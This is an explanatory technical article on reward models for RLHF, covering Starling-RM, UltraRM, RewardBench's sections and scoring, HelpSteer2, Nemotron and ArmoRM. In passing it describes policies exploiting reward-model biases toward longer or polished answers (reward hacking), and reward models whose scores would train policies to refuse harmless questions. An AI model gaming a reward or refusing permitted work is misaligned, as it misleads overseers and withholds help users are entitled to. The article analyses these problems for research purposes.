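In November 2023, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on MT-Bench than Starling-LM-7B, a remarkable result for a 7-billion-parameter model. But GPT-4 is the judge on both of the tests where the model improved. Its score fell slightly on MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions with fixed answers.

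When a user suggested a larger backbone in the discussion *Maybe you could try on Yi-34B*, the developers replied that the model still behaved in unstable and odd ways, which they wanted to fix before moving to a larger reward model. They also said that 7-billion-parameter models hallucinated a lot.

The company Nexusflow released that larger model, Starling-RM-34B, around March 2024. It kept the same training data and ranking loss but changed the backbone to Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Zhu, Frick and colleagues' *Starling-RM-34B* reports that accuracy rose from 76.2% to 80.7% on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous chatbots, from 68.4% to 71.2% on TruthfulQA, and from 76.7% to 78.2% on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The last gain is small for a model almost five times the size.

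The 34B reward model's effect on the policy is harder to determine. In *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 8.12 for the policy trained with it, 0.03 above the alpha version. The team had also switched to a newer OpenChat model and to PPO, so even that small difference can't be credited to the reward model.

### What RewardBench exposed

On RewardBench, both reward models showed a serious weakness that their developers' own accuracy tables had not revealed.

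UltraRM-13B scored 54.3 on the safety section, close to chance, because it quite consistently rewarded compliance, whether or not the request was harmful. In the subsets that Lambert and colleagues report, it preferred the refusal in only 18% of the pairs with a dangerous request and 21% of those with an offensive one. But when a harmless request merely contained an alarming word, as in a question about how to kill a computer process, it correctly preferred the helpful answer 94.8% of the time.

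This follows from the data, because Cui and colleagues intentionally left safety conversations out of UltraFeedback, harmlessness was not one of the four aspects GPT-4 rated, and they used only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They warned that models trained on UltraFeedback could still produce toxic output if prompted to. A developer who used UltraRM alone for RLHF would be rewarding the policy for answering dangerous requests.

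GPT-4's labels as such did not cause the problem. Starling-RM-34B also learned from them, and it scored 88.2 on safety, with 84% on dangerous requests and 93.6% on harmless requests that contain alarming words. Its developers wanted its reward scores to reflect harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

Starling-RM-7B's weak section was Chat Hard, where it scored 45.8, below chance. It was right about 80% of the time on the section's ordinary comparisons, but only 31.3% and 23.9% of the time on two subsets where the rejected answer is well written but responds to a slightly different prompt. Like OpenAssistant's DeBERTa ranker, it usually scored the wrong answer higher on these subsets, probably because of that answer's length or polish.

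More parameters only partly fixed this. The 34B version scored 57.2 on Chat Hard and 81.4 overall, fifth among the open models in the 2024 paper, but on the first of the two subsets mentioned above it got the same 31.3% as the smaller version. Nectar may be the reason, because all seven answers to each prompt were attempts at that prompt. A reward model could learn to rank them well by general quality while hardly checking whether an answer fits the question.

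### Passing on GPT-4's tastes

The Starling developers warned in the 34B model's documentation that it was likely to share GPT-4's preferences, "including longer responses and certain response format". Consistent biases like these are more troublesome than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over millions of comparisons. If GPT-4 always gives a little extra credit for length, more data only teaches the reward model that preference more precisely, and a policy trained on its scores will learn to write longer answers.

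GPT-4 also made many random mistakes. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, a 2024 paper on reward hacking, describes cases where GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. Devine copied Nectar's method for 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank each set of seven answers five times, shuffling them each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first in all five rankings. Nectar ranked each set only once, so chance had a considerable effect on its rankings, although GPT-4 may be more consistent on English prompts than on Devine's multilingual mix.

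Devine's remedy was to discard the half of the prompts where GPT-4's rankings agreed least. In five of six languages, a chat model trained on the rest matched or beat one trained on all of the prompts. NVIDIA gave up on prompted judges because they were less accurate than its own reward model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says the judges were right on 54% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, while the reward model was right on 87%.

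Nectar's GPT-4 rankings have stayed in use longer than the model that made them. *RankBuffer* (2026) uses Nectar's seven answers per prompt as reference points for placing new answers on a scale from worst to best. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) uses Nectar to test how well newer scorers, including a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, rank answers. In such a test, a reward model can lose points for disagreeing with GPT-4's 2023 preferences, even where people would now agree with the reward model.

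### Who may use the labels

OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. The Starling models therefore carry an Apache 2.0 licence with the condition that nobody uses them to compete with OpenAI, and the documentation for the 34B reward model describes it as a research preview for non-commercial use only. A university can work within these restrictions, but a company that wants to sell its own chat model takes a legal risk if it trains on Starling-RM's scores.

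OpenBMB released *UltraRM* (2023) under the permissive MIT licence, with no such condition. But UltraFeedback's ratings also came from GPT-4, and OpenBMB's licence can't waive OpenAI's terms for anyone who had agreed to them. NVIDIA later released HelpSteer2, a preference dataset licensed for commercial use, partly to give companies data without this problem.

For open developers in 2023, the case for AI feedback was still strong. It produced more than a million ratings, which no volunteer project could have matched at the time, and Cui and colleagues expected the labels to improve as the labelling models did. UltraRM's missing refusals could also be fixed by adding dangerous prompts and having GPT-4 rate harmlessness. GPT-4's bias toward long answers is harder to remove, because more GPT-4 labels would carry the same bias. The Decoder described human feedback as a possible next step for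 Nectar.

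## What did RewardBench measure, and what did its first leaderboard show?

UltraFeedback and Nectar came without test sets, so in early 2024 developers who trained reward models on them tested them on older data from Anthropic and OpenAI. Disagreement among the labellers of that older data made it hard to tell a good reward model from a very good one.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench on 20 March 2024. It published the test's code and data with a public leaderboard of more than 30 models, and invited developers to submit their own (Ai2, *RewardBench*, 2024). By June, Lambert and colleagues had tested more than 80 models.

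### Pairs with a checkable right answer

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The chosen answer is better for a reason people can check, so a good enough model should be able to reach 100% accuracy.

| Section | Pairs | Typical chosen answer | Typical rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong chat model's answer | A much weaker model's answer |
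| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that follows the instruction | A well-written answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a dangerous request, or a helpful reply to a harmless one | A harmful reply, or a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | A correct program or mathematical solution | A program with a bug, or a wrong solution |

The code pairs are the cleanest. They come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 programming problems in each of six languages, with a working solution and a buggy one for each problem.

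Each of the 447 mathematics pairs contains a reference solution written by a person and a wrong one written by a version of GPT-4. A reward model could therefore do well by recognising human writing, without checking the mathematics. Lambert and colleagues warn that the reasoning pairs may contain misleading cues of this general kind. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa ranker preferred the wrong solution in almost 96% of the mathematics pairs, so it seems to have responded to some such cue by favouring the GPT-4 solutions. It also got all 164 Python pairs right but only one of the 164 C++ pairs. Understanding the code would not produce that split, so either the ranker reacted to some irrelevant difference between the two versions or something went wrong when the test ran.

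Many of the safety pairs come from XSTest, a set of prompts for testing whether models refuse too readily. In one, the user asks how best to describe an assassination in a book. The chosen answer gives writing tips, and the rejected one declines to discuss violence. For 200 dangerous or offensive requests, the team used refusals from GPT-3.5 as the chosen answers because they were more varied and detailed than GPT-4's. The rejected answers, which were harmful, came from Dolphin, an uncensored version of the open model Mistral 7B.

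The team chose the chat pairs using existing scores, for example by pairing MT-Bench answers that GPT-4 had rated 10 with answers it had rated 1, and then read each pair. About 10% of the MT-Bench answers failed this review. Reviewers were instructed not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since leaving out hard pairs would make the test artificially easy.

Some bad pairs still passed review. Lambert and colleagues print one as an accepted example. Its prompt asks how often "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph. The chosen answer gives two for "Amazon" and the rejected answer gives one, but the word appears seven times. The chosen answer is closer, but reviewers often threw out other pairs because both answers were wrong.

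The team also kept a fifth section, Prior Sets, so that developers could compare results with earlier work. Its score is the average accuracy on four older test sets: Anthropic's helpfulness data, a small set of its helpful, honest and harmless comparisons, Stanford's Reddit data and OpenAI's summaries.

### Why one model has several totals

Most section scores are simple averages over the pairs. In Reasoning, code has more than twice as many pairs as mathematics, so RewardBench gives the two equal weight. The four older test sets also count equally, although one has 221 pairs and another has 9,000.

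The June 2024 leader was ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that combines several quality ratings into one score. It scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets. The team gave Prior Sets half weight because the older data is noisy and its tasks are not clearly defined. The total is therefore

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = \frac{400.35}{4.5} = 89.0.$$

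Without Prior Sets, ArmoRM's average across the four main sections is 363.2 / 4 = 90.8. Sources that give 89.0 and 90.8 for ArmoRM are describing the same results. The scores that *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) published in March are consistent with equal weights for all five sections. Under that rule, ArmoRM would have scored 87.5.

The difference affected the ranking because some models had no Prior Sets score, so the leaderboard averaged only their four main sections, where scores are usually higher. In *Separate Scores*, Haoxiang-Wang complained that ArmoRM ranked below a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that scored 89.0 for this reason, and asked for a column that excluded Prior Sets. The request was reasonable, since the two models' totals averaged different sections.

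Section scores also changed between versions of the paper. Tülu 2 70B, a chat model from the Allen Institute, scored 88.9 on Reasoning in the March version and 74.1 in the June version. A RewardBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its date and whether it includes Prior Sets.

Small score differences mean little in any version. The team gave no error bars, but a model that gets about 57% of the 456 Chat Hard pairs right has a standard error of about 2.3 points. On a subset with 47 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points.

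### Classifiers, DPO models and prompted judges

In March, 15 of the top 20 models were chat models trained with DPO, which RewardBench scored using their implicit rewards. Few developers had released classifiers, while DPO was popular and inexpensive. By June, eight of the top ten open models were classifiers, counting models that read both answers together.

The June results below include the average of the four main sections, which allows a fairer comparison with models without a Prior Sets score.

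| Model | Kind | Total | Four main sections | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | Classifier | 89.0 | 90.8 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 88.1 | 88.1 | – |
| Pair-preference Llama 3 8B | Pairwise classifier | 85.7 | 87.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | Prompted judge | 84.3 | 85.9 | 70.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Classifier | 81.4 | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | DPO | 77.4 | 81.0 | 48.4 |
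| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 79.0 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Prompted judge | 75.4 | 76.1 | 70.4 |

The DPO models did little better than guessing on Prior Sets, and some did worse, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 chat models, which scored between 41 and 47. The classifiers led partly because UltraRM and PairRM had been trained on data from the same sources as these tests. But the Starling models had not, and the 34B version still scored 71.4. Lambert and colleagues did not identify the cause of the gap.

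The leading classifiers also had a newer backbone, Llama 3, so their higher scores don't prove that a classifier is the better design. Models built on Mistral 7B give a closer comparison. The classifier RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3, against 74.8 for Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO. That gap of 4.5 points falls to 2.6 on the four main sections. The two models also trained on different data. Classifiers probably had a real but modest advantage on new kinds of prompt.

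DPO models are awkward to use as reward models because the evaluator also has to run the reference model. When the team substituted a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about chance. Leaving out the reference model lowered the average scores of 14 DPO models by 4.5 to 18 points.

Three Qwen chat models were an exception, gaining 25 to 36 points on the Chat section when scored without a reference model. Their documentation did not make clear which reference model Alibaba had used, so RewardBench may have tested them with the wrong one. Their low Chat scores with a reference model are therefore weak evidence about DPO.

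Lambert and colleagues had left prompted judges out of the March leaderboard because these judges often need a special prompt for each model and more computation per answer. The June version included them. The best classifier beat the best judge, but Gemini 1.5 Pro came close and had the highest Chat Hard score of any model, 80.6. Judges that people could download were much further behind. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 75.4, and Prometheus 2 8x7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, scored 75.3. ArmoRM was far smaller than either and did not have to write out a judgement, so developers with limited computing power had a clear reason to choose it.

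### Good answers to the wrong question

Nearly every strong model did well on the ordinary Chat pairs, where the top 20 open models scored between 81.6 and 99.4. The same models scored between 47.1 and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

Most of the difficulty comes from LLMBar, a set of comparisons that other researchers had built to fool LLM judges. In its largest adversarial subset, called Neighbor, the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction. If the prompt asked for a poem about a river, the rejected answer might be a good poem about a lake. In another subset, GPT-4 wrote a similar but different instruction for the rejected answer to follow, and in a third, it deliberately gave an unhelpful answer to the original instruction.

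ArmoRM got 67.9% of the Neighbor pairs right, more than twice Starling-RM-34B's score. Prompted judges also scored low on these pairs, with Claude 3 Opus at 32.8% and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 14.9%, although both did well on LLMBar's ordinary comparisons. A policy trained with a reward model that makes these mistakes could learn to write polished answers that don't closely address what the user asked.

High scores on these pairs can also be misleading. The smallest Qwen1.5 chat model, with half a billion parameters, got 75.4% of the Neighbor pairs right, more than ArmoRM. But it also scored the weak Alpaca 7B model's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's in 91% of the easiest chat pairs. A model that consistently scored plainer answers higher, whatever the instruction, would produce both results. Chat Hard scores are therefore most informative for models that also do well on Chat.

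Reward models often favour longer answers, so the team ran a separate test on 95 pairs from two chat models whose answers differed greatly in quality but had almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters). More than ten reward models still scored above 90%, so they could recognise better answers without length as a clue. The DeBERTa ranker scored 99.0% on the easy chat pairs but only 41.1% on these, which is consistent with heavy dependence on length.

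### Three safety profiles

The Safety section includes harmless prompts as well as harmful ones because a reward model could otherwise get a perfect score by always preferring refusals. Lambert and colleagues found that some models judged responses to both kinds of prompt well, some preferred refusals too often, and others preferred compliance even with dangerous requests. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right.

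| Model | Profile | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest: should refuse | XSTest: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | Balanced | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 2 70B | Balanced | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Refuses too much | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | Refuses too much | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | Complies too much | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 92.4 |

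A policy trained on Qwen's implicit reward would often learn to refuse harmless questions, while one trained on Zephyr Gemma's would learn to answer dangerous ones. UltraRM, which lacked safety data, also rewards answering dangerous questions.

Training data has a large effect on a model's pattern of scores. Hugging Face's Zephyr 7B alpha and beta differ only in how the developers filtered UltraFeedback, and the filtering for beta removed refusals. Alpha preferred the refusal for 48% of dangerous requests and beta for 30%. Their overall Safety scores were 74.3 and 61.0.

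Uneven scores can reflect a model's intended role rather than a defect. The PKU-Alignment group released its Beaver models as a pair, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model correctly preferred the refusal for 99% of dangerous requests but was right on only 35.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The reward model scored 3% and 78.8%, respectively. The two are meant to be used together, but RewardBench tests each alone. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair to systems with a separate safety classifier.

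The Safety totals also appear to contain a calculation error. The team lists 154 XSTest prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. With those counts, ArmoRM's Safety average is 90.5, not the published 92.2. Swapping the counts gives exactly 92.2 and also reproduces the published scores of Starling-RM-34B, UltraRM and Qwen1.5 14B. The swap favours cautious models: one that always preferred the refusal would score about 79 instead of 66. With the listed counts, Qwen1.5 14B drops from 76.3 to 71.2, while Starling-RM-34B loses only half a point. The swap does not affect the results for individual subsets, including those in the table above.

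### The missing link to RLHF

RewardBench showed which answers reward models scored higher, but the team had not yet trained policies with those models to see which worked best. Ai2 listed this as future work in March. In June, Lambert and colleagues called it a crucial next step and said experiments with best-of-N sampling and PPO were under way.

There were good reasons to doubt that the ranking would predict how well the models worked in reinforcement learning. The main sections contain only single-turn prompts. Most of the rejected answers come from a fixed group of 2023 models, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answer. The test also ignores the size of the scores, which matters there. The team's plots showed that few models had scores centred on zero, and the best distribution for training was still unknown. Contamination was another risk, since developers could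 train on the public chat tests that supplied some of RewardBench's pairs.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of policies trained with those models. But in 2025, Malik and colleagues found that scores on the harder RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with best-of-N results.

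## How did Nemotron and ArmoRM turn several quality ratings into one reward?

A preference pair records which answer won, but not why. If the chosen answer is more accurate, better organised and 300 words longer, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes its score up regardless of which difference mattered. Longer answers tend to win in preference data, so a reward model can get a low loss partly by scoring longer answers higher.

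In mid-2024 two teams tried to fix this by training reward models on a separate rating for each quality. NVIDIA paid people for a small set of careful ratings and used them to train models with 70 and 340 billion parameters. RLHFlow, a project by university and Salesforce researchers, trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on ratings from public datasets. Both teams had to decide how much each quality should count, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning need one number per answer.

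### HelpSteer2's careful ratings

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA collected ratings for 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT. The team kept only the users' messages, discarding ChatGPT's replies to avoid licensing trouble. For conversations with several turns, an in-house model wrote replacement replies. The rated answers came from NVIDIA's own models, the open model Mixtral 8x7B and human writers. Because the data contained no GPT-4 output, NVIDIA could publish it under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows commercial use.

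About 1,000 US-based annotators, hired through the company Scale AI, rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness, the overall rating of how well the answer serves the user
- correctness, including whether anything important is missing
- coherence, meaning clarity and consistency
- complexity, from language a child could follow to language only an expert would use
- verbosity, or how much detail the answer gives relative to what the user asked for

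At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters still disagreed too much. In total, it discarded about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing outlying ratings increases agreement however good the raters are. Agreement also rose from 0.17 for coherence and 0.29 for complexity, but only to about 0.43 for both.

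In this data, a reward model gains little by using length as a sign of quality, because the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06, down from 0.26 in NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so those two ratings carry almost the same information.

This care produced a better reward model. A Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 88.8 on RewardBench's four main sections. The same backbone scored 79.1 when trained on OpenAssistant's conversations, 73.9 on Anthropic's much larger set of comparisons, and 66.1 on the first HelpSteer, where a single annotator had rated each answer. NVIDIA chose the training settings for HelpSteer2 and reused them for the other datasets, which may exaggerate the gaps, but probably not by ten points.

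### Five ratings and one weighted sum

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward predicts the ratings directly. A linear layer reads the hidden state at the last token and returns five numbers, and training minimises their squared distance from the human ratings:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big(\hat r_i(x,y) - r_i\big)^2.$$

This is regression, which doesn't need pairs of answers and provides the fixed scale that the Bradley–Terry loss lacks. A correctness score near 4 is supposed to mean "completely correct" for any prompt, so a developer can filter a dataset by keeping only the answers above a threshold.

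To get a single reward, NVIDIA multiplies each predicted rating by a weight and adds the results. Its documentation on Hugging Face gives weights of 0.30 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity.

An example from NVIDIA's instructions to annotators shows how the sum works. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it includes any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No", and the other says the same thing in a full sentence. The table uses the human ratings from the example, whereas the reward model would use its own predictions.

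| Attribute | Weight | "No": rating | "No": points | Full sentence: rating | Full sentence: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 4 | 1.20 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 4 | 2.96 | 4 | 2.96 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 4 | 1.84 | 4 | 1.84 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | −0.66 |
| Total | | | 6.00 | | 5.51 |

The short answer wins by 0.49. Without the verbosity penalty, the full sentence would have won by 6.17 to 6.00, because the formula gives credit for complexity. An answer that goes up one point in both complexity and verbosity still gains 0.14, so a long answer can score higher if it sounds more expert.

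Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA chose the weights, including 0.47 for complexity, by searching for those that worked best on RewardBench, the same test they used to report the model's accuracy. This makes the score a little too high, although five weights can't overfit almost 3,000 pairs very badly. The search for the 70-billion-parameter model gave helpfulness a weight of 0.65, more than twice its weight in the other model, although both models learned from the same ratings. Helpfulness and correctness are so alike that shifting weight from one to the other has little effect on the total, so a single weight is a poor measure of how much an attribute matters. For training policies, the team dropped complexity and verbosity and used the other three attributes.

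The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* gives the large model's RewardBench score as 92.0, the highest at the time. According to the page *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, NVIDIA presented the model as a grader for synthetic training data and has since deprecated the hosted version.

### Ratings against preferences

Besides rating answers, the HelpSteer2 annotators had marked which answer in each pair was better, by how much (slightly better, better or much better), and why. NVIDIA released these preferences in October 2024. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used them in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to compare regression with Bradley–Terry training on the same prompts and answers, which no public dataset had allowed before.

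The two kinds of label mostly agree. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

The team also wanted to use the strength of each preference. Llama 2's margin, which UltraRM adopted too, puts the strength $m$ inside the Bradley–Terry formula. The team tried putting it outside:

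$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $m$ is 1, 2 or 3. Suppose one answer is much better ($m$ = 3) and the reward model scores it one point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.313 and the scaled loss 0.940. With the margin inside the formula, the loss is 2.127, a heavy penalty for a pair that the model has ordered correctly. If the model gets the same pair wrong by three points, the scaled loss is 9.146 and the margin loss 6.002. Scaling therefore puts more of the pressure on serious mistakes.

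All the models below started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin inside | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

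A total score at this level has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch are tied. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues similarly think the choice of method matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded.

In the best recipe, the team trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings and then continued training on preferences with the scaled loss. This scored 93.7, while the opposite order scored only 92.2. Making the pairs from the ratings instead of using the annotators' direct comparisons gave 92.9, so the comparisons seem to help. For the final version, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the team took the change that preference training had made to the network's weights and extended it by about half, which raised the score to 94.1.

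That was the top score among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024, just ahead of a Skywork model at 93.8. The gap is too small to show which model was better.

Forty-two of the dataset's prompts shared a run of seven words with RewardBench prompts, and retraining without them lowered the 93.7 model's score to 93.3. On Chat Hard, Skywork's model scored 91.4 and NVIDIA's scored 85.7. Almost all of Skywork's lead came from subsets where GPT-4 had supplied the right answers, and the NVIDIA team points out that Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements. On the subsets people had labelled, the two models were within 2.2 points of each other.

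NVIDIA's most accurate model returns one number with no fixed scale instead of rating the five attributes. On RewardBench's answers, its scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be a chosen answer as a rejected one.

The change may also have affected length. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 1,729 characters per answer on MT-Bench. PPO with the older five-attribute 70B reward model shortened its answers to 1,506 characters, while PPO with the new reward model lengthened them to 1,843. The policy trained with the new model still scored higher on Arena Hard, which uses difficult user prompts and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, at 58.6 against 49.3. The two reward models had different backbones, so the number of attributes may not be the cause of these differences.

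With REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy reached 85.0 on Arena Hard, and its answers grew to 2,200 characters. Its win rate on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length also rose from 38.1% to 57.6%, so the gain didn't come only from longer answers.

### RLHFlow's mixture and FsfairX

RLHFlow couldn't afford to hire annotators. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, combined public preference datasets instead. The mixture goes by the name Preference 700K, although the counts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) add up to about 796,000 pairs:

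| Source | Pairs |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 |
| UltraInteract (reasoning problems) | 161,927 |
| Anthropic helpfulness data | 115,396 |
| Stanford's Reddit data | 93,301 |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 26,874 |
| Capybara (conversations) | 14,811 |
| Orca (instructions) | 6,926 |

UltraFeedback supplies 43% of the pairs, so GPT-4's preferences still have a large influence.

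The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the mixture for one pass with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The resulting classifier, FsfairX, scored 86.4 on RewardBench's Reasoning section, 24 points above UltraRM-13B. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the added reasoning and safety data and the stronger backbone.

FsfairX's scores also depended less on length, with an average correlation of 0.06 across answers to 2,000 prompts, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM. Even so, a policy trained on its choices over several rounds of DPO wrote much longer answers than the model it started from. Subtracting 0.001 points per character from the reward cut the average length by 42%. This raised the policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 31.3 to 38.1 but lowered its Arena Hard score from 29.1 to 22.1. A fixed penalty per character doesn't account for questions that need long answers.

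### How ArmoRM computes a reward

ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, builds on FsfairX. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed FsfairX's scoring layer and froze the rest of the network.

The ArmoRM team first fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 attributes from the backbone's hidden state at the last token. Five attributes come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset of rated code. The others cover safety and general quality. The team rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. No answer has ratings for all 19 attributes, so they left the missing ones out of the loss. Because the backbone was frozen, this step was ordinary linear regression, and the team ran it on a CPU.

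Most of the predicted attributes rose with verbosity, so the team subtracted a share of the predicted verbosity score from each:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose two answers have helpfulness scores of 0.80 and 0.75 and verbosity scores of 0.70 and 0.40. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, the corrected scores are 0.625 and 0.650, so the shorter answer now scores higher. The correction removes the correlation only on average, so it can unfairly lower the score of a long answer when the prompt calls for detail.

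The last part is a gating network, a small neural network that reads the prompt and sets the weights. NVIDIA's weights are the same for every prompt, but safety should count for more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. The gating network reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, and returns 19 weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

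$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

In a simplified case with two attributes, answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer B scores 0.4 and 0.9. B wins by 0.80 to 0.42 if the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8, but A wins by 0.84 to 0.45 if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

The team trained the gate on about a million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The rewards lie close together, so the team multiplied them by a learned constant, which started at 100, before applying the loss. At 100, a difference of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88. One graphics card was enough to train the gate.

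### A small model close to a large one

The table gives RewardBench results from 2024, without Prior Sets:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX 8B | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3 70B with HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
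| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |

ArmoRM scored 1.2 points below the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, a model more than 40 times as large. The gap shrinks to 0.3 points when Prior Sets is given half weight. Nemotron led by ten points on Chat Hard, but ArmoRM was still the practical choice for most developers, and Skywork later used it to label training data.

ArmoRM gained about 11 points over FsfairX on both Chat Hard and Reasoning with the same frozen backbone, so FsfairX's hidden states must have contained useful information that its single scoring layer didn't use. It is less clear that the 19 attributes explain the gain, because the gate's training data included 80,000 pairs of mathematical reasoning steps and 50,000 pairs of code answers that were not in FsfairX's mixture. Wang, Xiong and colleagues compared the finished model with FsfairX, several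 other reward models and prompted GPT-4 judges, but reported no tests of its separate parts, such as removing the gate or the length correction. They also did not retrain a single scoring layer on the new pairs, which would have been the most informative comparison.

High RewardBench scores also don't show whether the length problem was solved. *RM-Bench* (2024), a later test of style bias, evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

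### Do attribute scores explain a judgement?

Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who could see that split would know the model was biased and could remove the length part. ArmoRM's rewards can be split this way. Its weights depend only on the prompt, so the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is exactly the sum of 19 weighted differences, one per attribute.

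But this doesn't explain the attribute scores. If an answer gets a low correctness score, the developer still doesn't know which statement was wrong, or whether an error caused the low score. The score is a linear function of the same opaque hidden state that FsfairX used. Either a true statement or a confident tone could raise it, and only tests on edited answers would show which one did.

The weights are also a poor guide to people's reasons. The NVIDIA team had a language model sort the annotators' written justifications by topic. About 61% discussed correctness, 30% coherence and only 8% complexity. Yet Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives complexity slightly more weight than coherence. The search selected weights that predict RewardBench's labels, not weights that reflect what people care about.

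The separate ratings didn't make NVIDIA's later model more accurate either. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, compared with 92.4 for all five attributes. A model trained to write a justification before choosing an answer did worse, scoring 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better answer. That experiment used fewer than 7,000 examples in free-form prose, and NVIDIA later returned to reward models that write out their judgements.

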